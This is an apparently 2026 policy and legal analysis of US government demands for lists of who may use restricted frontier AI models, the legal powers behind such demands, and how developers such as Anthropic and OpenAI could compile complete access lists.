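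Concern about safeguards is a reason to test the model, but reviewing customers needs a further argument. That argument is probably that safeguards might fail in the first weeks, and a failure does less damage when every user is known and unlikely to be hostile. Roytburg and Nolan similarly describe the aim as keeping the model's abilities away from criminals and hostile states. This is a sensible case for a small preview. It does not show that officials were better able than OpenAI to choose the participants, although they may have had intelligence about some companies that OpenAI lacked.

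### Why OpenAI called it a short-term step

In its announcement, OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. The company had accepted it as the best way to reach a wider release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on the framework and a repeatable process for later models.

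Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government picking the customers, The Indian Express reported. A test result applies to the model whoever buys it, while a decision about one customer can put that company ahead of or behind its competitors. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan said that without published criteria or an appeal process, an excluded company would have no legal recourse. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime.

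Altman also had a commercial interest in a fast, wide release, so principle was not his only reason for objecting. The restriction did turn out to be short, with customer-by-customer review lasting at most 13 days. OpenAI expected to add more companies in the second week, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July and said it was expanding preview access globally in the meantime, so the review may have ended two days before the launch.

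On the day of the launch, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration. Smillie (2026) noted in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that he did not describe them. Altman now called government testing good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next review to be much smoother.

The list of about 20 partners lost most of its security value once anyone could use GPT-5.6, though it still recorded who got access two weeks early. Lists for Mythos 5 or OpenAI's restricted cyber models stay relevant for longer because those models are not generally available.

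### The August framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the administration had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went through it with AI companies the next day. The White House decided not to publish it, so most of what is known about its contents comes from anonymous people briefed on the meetings.

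It is not known whether the framework requires developers to name their recipients. Before the meetings, Axios expected it to cover which trusted partners would get early access. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that this was still unclear. If the framework follows the executive order, officials will help choose the partners and so will know who they are. Developers still might not have to report partners added later or prove that the list is complete.

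The reported provision closest to access accounting covers the government's review period of up to 30 days. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, the model would be stored in a high-security environment during the review, employees' access to it would be limited, and detailed logs of who used it would be required. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. The word could also refer to government staff, since the order calls for protection against insider risks when the government has access. Either way, the logs would cover a period before the other trusted partners receive the model, so they would not show which customers had it. The press accounts do not explain who would keep or check the logs.

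Some other reported features affect how much the government would learn about recipients:

- The framework applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. A developer may therefore not know in advance whether officials will expect a say over its partners.
- Open models are excluded. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so its developer could not compile a complete access list in any case.
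- Various officials would run the review, with no single agency in charge. Unless the framework names one office to receive the list of partners, a developer could again tell one part of the government while another felt uninformed, as may have happened with Anthropic.
- Developers may go on with A/B testing during development, in which they give different groups of users different versions and compare the results. The White House accepted this request from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. If such tests involve ordinary customers, some people could use an unreleased model without being on any list of trusted partners.

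Accounts also differ on whether the companies accepted the framework. Nolan wrote that those at the meeting had agreed to it. Campus Technology reported that the White House had announced no agreement and that no participant had publicly described one. The companies may have agreed at the meeting without signing anything.

### What officials knew about Astra's testers

GPT-6 Astra was the first major OpenAI release after the framework. OpenAI rated its cyber abilities "Critical" and said on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced security functions at first. It planned to widen defensive use through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI set this limit for its own safety reasons, whereas it had restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

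A spokesperson said at a press briefing that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. The spokesperson described them as "individuals and organizations" responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI may still have given the names to officials in private.

Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra before release. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it." He was talking about a review of the model and did not say in the interview whether officials had seen or approved the list of testers. By contrast, OpenAI had said publicly when it launched GPT-5.6 that the government knew who was taking part.

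The government therefore knew at least that some of its own staff were testing Astra, and it had examined the model. If OpenAI used the framework's procedure for choosing trusted partners, officials would also have known who the other testers were, but there is no public confirmation that it did.

### Congress and foreign governments

On 3 August, Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Warner and three other Democratic senators wrote to senior administration officials about the review process. They asked which agencies would decide that a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal, and they wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days. As Campus Technology describes the letter, the senators did not ask who had access to restricted models, although knowing which agencies decide would help show where access lists go.

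Foreign governments have an interest in the lists partly because they may want to be on them. In August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the US framework. Axios reported that the European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond to repeated requests. If foreign governments did qualify, US officials would have a say in which allies could use an American company's model early, and those allies' names would appear on a list held in Washington.

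### The demands compared

The table sorts the US demands by when the government learns about a recipient and by whether the developer has a legal duty to comply. Several are hard to classify, usually because the terms are unpublished or the government and the developer describe them differently. Only the Commerce Department's licence requirements for Anthropic are clearly binding.

| Demand or arrangement | Notice, approval or later accounting | Voluntary or binding |
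|---|---|---|
| White House review of Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, probably May 2026 | Approval | Informal; terms unpublished |
| Licence requirement for Mythos and Fable, 12 June, eased for the organisations in Annex A on 26 June | Approval | Binding until 30 June |
| One official's reported wish that Anthropic account for everyone who had received Mythos, June | Later accounting | Unclear; absent from the published parts of the letters |
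| Anthropic's undertaking to report malicious activity, 30 June | Later accounting, for misuse only | An undertaking; Commerce could reimpose controls if Anthropic broke it |
| Joint selection of trusted partners under the order of 2 June | Names before access; the order does not settle who has the final say | Voluntary |
| Review of OpenAI's customers for GPT-5.6, from 26 June | Notice in OpenAI's announcement; approval in Altman's memo | Voluntary in law, with strong pressure to comply |
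| Access logs during government review under the August framework | Later accounting, for users during the review only | Voluntary |
| Government review of GPT-6 Astra, before its September release | None established; officials reviewed the model | Voluntary |
| Joint vetting for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, autumn 2026 | A check before access; unclear who has the final say | Legal status unclear |

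## What legal power does a government have to demand an access list?

No US statute specifically lets an official demand the names of everyone who has access to a restricted model. The government has to rely on powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as licensing exports, investigating companies and managing defence supplies. Officials can use several of these powers to get customers' names, but usually only some of the names, or only for a particular purpose. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order had the clearest legal force of any US demand that year, but it depended on the disputed idea that a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export.

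### The two authorities in the June letter

In his 12 June letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports with both civilian and military uses. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under that law.

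Section 4817 covers emerging technologies essential to national security. The government must first identify such a technology through a process that includes a public comment period, according to the text on FindLaw. The Secretary then controls it, if necessary through interim measures such as informing a company that it needs a licence. The interim power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", so the public process seems to come before even an interim control. No one has reported that the government ran such a process for Mythos or Fable. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, as Dawn reported. The expert was probably referring to the private letter, because the department had already controlled some emerging technologies through published rules.

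Section 744.22(b) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company individually, without any public process, that it needs a licence for "specific exports". BIS may do this only if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with foreign military intelligence. The section covers a limited group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick required a licence for every destination and every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls his choice of section odd and points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis to see a risk, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on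 those grounds.

Is-informed letters are routine. BIS sent some to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters normally concern particular trading partners and often precede a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign person in the world.

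Four House members from both parties questioned the order's legal basis six days after it was issued. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, contains their twelve questions, including whether the department had followed the process for identifying an emerging technology and, if not, what authority it had to skip that process.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered this at his July hearing before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global reported him as saying that other departments had not reviewed the June letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said that is-informed letters do not require their sign-off. He added that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did the technical assessment of the models.

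Kessler's answer works for section 744.22(b), which has no such review. It is less convincing for section 4817, because that section requires an interagency process for identifying emerging technologies. The department may have cited both sections so that the order would stand if one of them failed. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected more generally that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

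### How a licence requirement produces names

Since the published parts of the June letter do not ask for past recipients, names would have reached the government through the licensing procedure, which works as follows:

1. The developer applies to BIS for a licence. The application has to identify the parties to the transaction, including the purchaser, the recipient and the end user. Under section 744.22 the applicant must also include everything it knows about any military-intelligence use or user, according to PocketLaw's *Section 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*.
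2. BIS refuses the licence, grants it, or grants it with conditions. A condition can require the developer to report later on who received the item.
3. The developer keeps its records of the export for five years under Part 762 of the regulations. These include contracts, correspondence and financial records.
4. BIS or another federal agency can ask to inspect and copy those records, and the developer must produce them.

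Refusing to produce the records is itself a violation. The Act allows civil penalties of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Licensing would still have given the government an incomplete access list, because export law concerns foreign countries and foreign persons. A US company whose users were all citizens or permanent residents would not have needed a licence. Many US organisations came under the June order only because they employed foreign nationals. Annex A was broader than the licensing power in one way, because it named US institutions whether or not they had foreign staff.

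Anthropic also had little to gain from applying for a license. Lutnick required an "individually-validated license", which suggests a separate decision for each case, and Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic would have disclosed customers' names in requests that the department expected to refuse. Published accounts of the dispute mention no application. The two sides negotiated Annex A instead.

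The record-keeping duty in Part 762 could be more useful to the government than the licence requirement, because it applies to exports subject to the regulations even when they need no licence. It could therefore cover foreign recipients who used Mythos Preview from April onwards, and those who gained access after Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, but only if giving someone remote access is an export. If it is not, BIS could still demand records about a transfer of weights, but Part 762 would not cover an ordinary customer who used the model online.

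BIS also has lighter options than licensing. Section 4813 of the Act lets Commerce require information it needs to administer export controls, and Commerce can ask for advance notice of an export instead of requiring a licence. A notice rule would give officials the names of foreign recipients before they got access, without officials having to decide on each one separately. Like the record-keeping duty, it would cover remote customers only if remote access counts as an export.

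### The dispute over remote use

BIS has long treated remote computing as a service, not an export. In 2009 it advised that a company does not export anything merely by selling access to computing capacity. In 2011 it concluded that such a company did not need deemed-export licences for the foreign staff who ran its network. In 2014 it took a similar view of software that customers abroad use online without receiving a copy. The three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown, and companies across the industry rely on them. The law firm Crowell & Moring still described this as the bureau's position in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (January 2026).

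The order is the main source for the government's contrary position. Lutnick treated access to the models as a "release" of technology, which triggers the deemed-export rule. The department did not respond when Reuters asked about its authority, so lawyers have had to work out what it might argue. The possible arguments differ in what they count as the exported item.

The simplest interpretation is that the weights are the item subject to export control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers weights the best fit with export control. The previous administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but the current one does not enforce that rule. A control on weights would reveal little about customers, though, because the weights of a model such as Mythos stay on the developer's servers. For Mythos, the control would apply mainly to Anthropic's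 foreign employees.

Commerce could also argue that access amounts to a release because a user can copy the model's abilities through *distillation*, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this, which gives the argument some weight. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the regulations do not treat potential access to a technology as a release. It compares distillation with recovering source code, the instructions a programmer writes, from the finished program that a computer runs. Giving a foreign national in the US the finished program is not a deemed export, even though recovering the source code from it is possible with enough work. The argument is also weaker for a restricted model than for a public one, because a developer with a hundred or so vetted recipients is more likely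 to notice huge numbers of questions from one account.

Another possible theory is that each answer from a model is an export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items, and a detailed attack plan from a model might qualify. A separate Just Security analysis of model outputs concluded that frontier models can probably generate controlled technical information. This theory avoids the problem of whether anything was released, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole, and he did not identify which controlled items their answers would help someone make. The theory would also make the government's task much harder, because officials would need to know who received which answer, and an access list would show only names.

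According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on an exemption for software that is already widely available. The exemption fits Fable 5, which was on general sale, better than it fits Mythos 5.

The public evidence favors the view that ordinary remote use is not an export. BIS's own published advice supports that view, and the government has offered no detailed argument for its new one. But the advice does not settle the question, because BIS gave it before models like Mythos existed, and an agency can change its interpretation of its own rules.

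### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress would resolve part of the dispute. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would let Commerce license remote access to controlled items if their use could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks this power now, since Congress would not need to grant a power the department already had. That inference is reasonable but limited, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt. When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, they said only that existing law "does not explicitly address" remote access (Senator McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote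 Access Security Act*, 2025).

The bill's supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies that rent advanced AI chips through the cloud. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly even for that purpose. A developer could argue that a finished model is not infrastructure. The House version refers more broadly to items under export control, but Commerce would still have to show that the model is one. If it succeeded, it could require licences for remote users abroad, and so obtain their names, without treating their access as an export.

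The Remote Access Security Act was not law in early December 2026. After the House vote, it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* still described it in late November as having passed only the House. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* lists all three, and the Act is not among them.

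### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One lawsuit could have tested the department's interpretation. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for attorneys, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary ruling blocking its enforcement, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

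Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable was covered by an exemption for "informational materials" in the law behind US sanctions. The government lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The case produced no ruling on whether remote use is an export.

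Another challenger would face a difficult case. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that plaintiffs normally use to challenge a federal agency. They can still argue that an agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but courts seldom accept the second argument when a plaintiff cannot rely on that law. A short-lived order is also hard to challenge, because the government can withdraw it before a judge decides. Legion's suit was about losing access, so even a ruling in its favor would not have determined whether Anthropic had to identify its customers.

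### Subpoenas and other investigative powers

A subpoena is the most direct way to obtain an existing access list. Section 4820 of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department require books and records and issue subpoenas to enforce export controls. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand records if its inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not first need evidence that someone broke the law. If Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security were investigating whether Mythos had reached Chinese military intelligence, it would have a good reason to ask for recipients' names, including those of US companies through which a foreign user might have gained access.

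The developer could object that export law does not cover remote access. Courts often enforce a subpoena without first deciding whether the agency's law covers the conduct under investigation, so the objection would be less effective against a subpoena than against a licence requirement. BIS would still have to explain why it needed every name. A request for recipients with foreign owners would be easier to defend than one for all recipients, including a local water company.

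Since December 2022, Congress has also let BIS control activities of US persons that relate to specific foreign military, security or intelligence services, as the bureau explained in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), a proposed rule. This power covers what a US company does, whether or not anything crosses a border, so BIS could try to use it against remote service to a foreign intelligence agency. That would justify questions about suspect recipients, but it would not by itself support a demand for the whole access list.

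The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, can order a company to file a special report under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company and Microsoft about their investments and partnerships. Such an order can require a company to name its customers, even if the FTC has not accused anyone of wrongdoing. The order's purpose has to fall within the commission's work, so this power is better suited to investigating whether a developer favours its investors with early access than to investigating foreign spies.

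### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, lets the president require information from companies. The government mainly uses this power to survey industries that defence depends on. President Biden relied on the Act in his October 2023 AI order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report on training, safety tests and who owned and possessed the weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

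The Biden order came close to requiring an access list, but it covered model weights, not remote customers. An order under the same power could probably require developers to identify those customers, provided the president connected the requirement to national defence. That connection would be easier to make for a model that finds flaws in military and power-grid software than for a general chatbot. The power also depends on Congress, which has to renew most of the Act periodically.

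### Requests from Congress

Congressional committees can subpoena a developer for customers' names if the names are relevant to legislation or oversight, but individual members can only request them. The four House members' letter was a request, and they sent it to Commerce, not Anthropic. They asked about the department's legal authority, its tests and its criteria for restoring access, but not about who had been using the models. They offered to receive answers in a classified meeting if necessary. If members sent a developer a similar letter requesting an access list, the developer could refuse unless a committee then issued a subpoena.

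### The EU AI Act

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to provide the information needed to assess the developer's compliance with the Act. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. It has been able to enforce the rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer, including for giving incorrect or misleading answers, up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

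The standard documentation the Act requires covers matters such as the model's design, its acceptable uses and how the developer distributes it, but not customers' names. The Commission could still ask for names if a developer relied on vetting recipients to reduce a serious risk, since officials might need to see whom it had approved. This would be a reasonable use of Article 91, but it remains an interpretation. The Act must also apply to the model, which is clearest when the developer supplies it in the EU. A developer that gave access only to US organisations could argue that it had not put the model on the European market.

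### State laws on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, information such as its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

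Neither law requires a developer to submit its customers' names. A report on a serious incident might identify the account involved, but a developer could comply without listing the organisations that had used the model safely. Federal legislation could change what states can require. The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal, would set national minimum safeguards for powerful models, Kasanmascheff reports, but its November draft would generally let states keep laws that are at least as protective.

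### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act limits how federal agencies collect information from the public. When an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or organisations within a year, it generally needs approval from the White House's budget office after two rounds of public notice. A company can use the lack of approval as a defence against a penalty for not answering. The Act also covers voluntary requests, so an agency generally needs approval even if it calls its framework voluntary.

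A request to Anthropic alone falls below the threshold, even if the list has hundreds of names, because the Act counts those who have to answer. The handful of companies with models like Mythos would also seem too few to reach it, but the budget office's rules presume that a request to all or most of an industry involves ten or more respondents, however few companies the industry has. An agency that asked every frontier developer for an access list would probably have to rebut this presumption or seek approval. A standard questionnaire sent to the 111 organisations on Anthropic's spring list would clearly exceed the threshold, unless almost all of those organisations were federal agencies.

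The Act exempts administrative investigations of specific companies, criminal investigations and intelligence work. BIS could therefore subpoena a developer over a suspected diversion without approval from the budget office. By contrast, for a regular, industry-wide reporting scheme, the Act would mostly add months of public notice, during which companies could object to the questions.

### City of Los Angeles v. Patel

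The closest well-known case about customer lists is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Los Angeles required hotels to record details about each guest, including name, address, vehicle and payment method, and to keep the records for 90 days. Police could demand to see the records on the spot, and refusing was a crime. The court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before complying.

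The court did not object to the duty to keep guest records. It also said police could use a simple administrative subpoena, as long as the owner could ask a judge to cancel it before facing a penalty. The case therefore gives a developer a right to challenge a demand before complying, but does not entitle it to keep the list secret. The right to challenge belongs to the business that holds the records, so a recipient on the list may have no similar claim.

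*Patel* applies most naturally to inspections under Part 762, if BIS demanded an access list immediately and treated a refusal as a violation. The government might reply that exporting dangerous technology is a closely regulated industry, where the constitutional rules on inspections are looser. The Supreme Court has recognised only four such industries (alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards) and refused to add hotels. A court might hesitate to add AI developers, which needed no federal licence to sell their models until 2026.

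A later case involved a demand more like one for an access list. In 2019 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked a city law that required Airbnb and similar companies to hand over data about nearly all their hosts every month. The judge applied *Patel* and found the demand too broad because the city wanted the records whether or not it suspected a particular host. A law requiring developers to keep sending officials every recipient's name could face the same objection. But access lists are much shorter than Airbnb's records and usually name organisations, and the government would have a stronger security reason for wanting them.

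*Patel* would help a developer least in the situation Anthropic faced in June. When a company submits names in a licence application, or in talks to get a restriction lifted, there is no inspection for a judge to review. The company can withhold the names, but it may then have to keep its model offline.

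## What must a complete access list contain, and how is it compiled?

Before compiling an access list, the developer and the authority have to agree on what counts as one recipient. The same users can be counted as one parent company, several contracting entities (the companies that accepted the developer's terms), more accounts and many more people. After that, most of the work is combining records that the developer already keeps in different places. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department appears to have published a format for such a list, so the best guides are the gaps that caused trouble in June 2026 and the information that Anthropic and OpenAI now collect from applicants.

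### What counts as one recipient

In a hypothetical bank group, an American bank and its London securities firm have each accepted a developer's terms. Each has one account for staff who use a chat application and another for programmers who call the model through the API. The four accounts have 160 seats but only 120 users, because 40 people hold two seats each. The total could correctly count this as one group, two companies, four accounts or 120 people.

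The developers' vocabulary makes the list harder to compile. To Anthropic, an "organization" is an account with an ID number, and one company may have several. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a company's Claude account and its account for Claude Console, the company's API service, are separate organisations that must apply separately. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, identifies the account by its ID number and limits the approval to that organisation. A count of approved organisations could therefore be well above the number of companies.

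Within months, OpenAI changed the unit it approves for access. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. By November, its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* said customers could often use approved projects inside a larger API organisation. If a company replaced one reserved organisation with three projects, the count of approved units would rise from one to three without any new users.

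The Commerce Department listed legal entities. The passage of the 26 June letter that Semafor quoted refers to "entities identified in Annex A" but not to their affiliates, so listing a parent company may not have covered a subsidiary with its own staff and contract. Differences in what is counted may also partly explain why the published totals for Mythos conflict.

An access list is best organised by contracting entity, because the entity usually has a registration number, has agreed to the developer's terms, and can be named in a government licence. An independent researcher who applies alone is the exception, and counts as one recipient. Each entry should name the parent company as an owner and list the accounts under the entity. From this list, an authority can work out any of the other totals except the number of people.

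People make a poor main unit for an access list because teams change and some end users are software. OpenAI lets approved services, as well as approved users, work with a project's API key, the secret code that a program sends with each request. One such service might use the model more than a whole department does.

### What each entry should record

Ten fields cover most of what officials wanted to know in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI already collect nearly all of them in some form.

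| Field | Why an authority needs it | What the developers collect |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name | To tell apart companies with similar names and match their records | Anthropic takes the legal name, address and registration number; OpenAI runs a business identity check |
| Country | Export rules and the risk of diversion depend on it | Anthropic takes the address |
| Owners | A parent company may be able to direct the recipient | Neither names ownership in its published instructions |
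| Purpose | To compare later use with what the developer approved | Both ask for a description of the security work |
| Model version | Approvals and government orders apply to particular models | OpenAI approves GPT-6 Cyber separately from its other cyber models |
| Safeguard setting | It affects which requests the model will refuse | Both place recipients in tiers |
| Access route | It determines who holds the account and who can close it | Anthropic has customers link their cloud accounts; OpenAI specifies the approved route |
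| Start and end dates | To establish who had access on a particular day | Both separate approval from activation |
| Number of end users | To judge how widely a recipient has spread its access | Anthropic counts seats in its two higher tiers |
| Who approved it | To settle later disputes about who knew | Anthropic reviews its highest tier with the US government |

*Country* can mean where a company is registered or where its testers are. An entry should give both, because a company registered in Ohio may have its testers in Poland. *Country* can also mean each tester's nationality, which takes more work to establish.

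SK Telecom's case shows why the list needs an *owners* field. Officials' suspicions, which the South Korean carrier denies, seem to have concerned its parent group. Nobody could have assessed them from the carrier's name and country alone. OpenAI's business identity check may cover owners, as such checks often do, but its guidance does not specify. Anthropic probably has some ownership information. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the risks Anthropic weighs when considering an applicant, including that someone could divert the model's capabilities or force the recipient to give access. Both risks are hard to judge without knowing who controls the applicant.

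The *model version* matters because some early testers kept the older Mythos Preview when Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the June order. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos among them, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. On 19 June, a list of "Mythos users" with no version field would have mixed organisations that could use a Mythos model with others that could not.

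The *safeguard setting* needs its own field because it depends on both the model and the tier. OpenAI relaxes refusals on its GPT-6 Sol model for both Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red. It relaxes them on GPT-6 Astra only for Red, so Blue customers get the same safeguards on Astra as the general public. Customers can also choose the setting for each API request. The access list should therefore give the most permissive setting each recipient may use, and the access log can record the setting they chose.

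The access route affects what the developer can find out later. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support the human review of automated safety flags that Anthropic normally requires. For now, Anthropic admits Bedrock customers to the programme only if they are exempt from its data-retention rule. If an authority wanted to examine such a customer's requests, Anthropic might never have stored them.

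The *purpose* field should include whom the work is for. OpenAI asks near the start of its *Request Daybreak Access* form whether the applicant is a government body or works for one. The answer matters because OpenAI sets extra terms for government access, which allow a contractor to use the model only to support the approved government work. The same contractor might have a second approval for its own security, and the list should record the two approvals in separate entries.

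*Who approved it* should cover the government's side as well as the developer's. A record of which office Anthropic had told, and on what date, would have narrowed the June dispute over late names.

### What applicants already have to provide

At Anthropic, an owner or administrator of the account applies for the whole organisation. The applicant provides the company's details, a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, describes the security work, and attests to the organisation's security controls. Higher tiers require more. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must give its name, leader and approximate size, along with proof of a security programme. A testing firm can instead show evidence such as full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry and warns that a LinkedIn profile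 is usually not enough.

Applicants to OpenAI fill in a form and complete a "Know Your Business" check through the identity-verification company Persona, and OpenAI then makes its own checks. Because OpenAI's decision, according to the company, identifies the approved users, the workspace or API organisation, the models and the products in which the customer may use them, it is already close to an entry in an access list.

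OpenAI's contract also makes the customer responsible for keeping the information accurate. Under terms published by August 2026, the signer must certify after reasonable inquiry that the answers are accurate, and the customer must report changes in writing. Failure to report them is a material breach. The contract defines "approved access credentials" as the organisation ID, API keys and specific end-user IDs, which connects a legal entity to its accounts. Applicants must be willing to provide more information both before and after they get access, so if a government asked about owners, OpenAI could ask its customers without renegotiating the contract.

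Anthropic's records may be least complete for some of the recipients with the widest access. Anthropic did not require former Glasswing members to reapply when it moved them into Specialized Access. It presumably checked them when they joined Glasswing, but it may have asked different questions. To complete their entries, Anthropic would have to consult older contracts or ask the members.

### The compilation procedure

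The developer can build the list in seven steps.

1. **Draw up the contract list.** The developer collects every agreement that gives an outsider the model, including research agreements and government contracts that involve no sale. For Anthropic, this would mean the old Glasswing agreements as well as applications to the current programme.

2. **Match contracts to accounts and keys.** Each contract should lead to at least one account, and each account with access to the restricted model should lead back to a contract. A contract without an account may belong to a recipient that never started. An account without a contract needs an explanation, which could be an internal test, a clerical error or an intruder.

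3. **Add recipients that came by other routes.** These include customers of cloud platforms, contractors, outside evaluators and anyone who reached the model through another recipient. For example, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that British counterparts of the US National Security Agency said they had access through the UK AI Security Institute. A contract list would give the institute's name but might omit the intelligence agencies.

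4. **Remove duplicates.** A company that uses the model directly, through Amazon and through Google may appear three times under slightly different names. Registration numbers are safer than names for matching. The developer should merge the entries and keep all the accounts, because it would have to close each one to end the company's access.

5. **Separate invited, approved, activated and revoked recipients.** An invited organisation has an offer but has not passed the checks. An approved one has passed them, and an activated one can use the model now. A revoked recipient has lost its access but stays on the list with an end date.

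6. **Fix a cut-off time.** The developer states every recipient's status at one moment, such as midnight UTC on the last day of the month. Otherwise a company that moves from one account to another while staff are collecting the data could appear twice or disappear.

7. **Have a named officer sign.** The officer certifies the date, the unit of account, the records that staff searched and any routes they could not cover. Anthropic and OpenAI already require this kind of accountability from some customers, and a government could reasonably expect it from the developers.

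Deciding who counts as a recipient in step 3 takes some judgement, because many people now receive a restricted model's findings without using the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. It argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model.

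Anthropic's current rules offer a workable test. In a "managed service", a contractor's staff use the model, and the customer sees only finished work they have reviewed. In a "constrained product", customers use a tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

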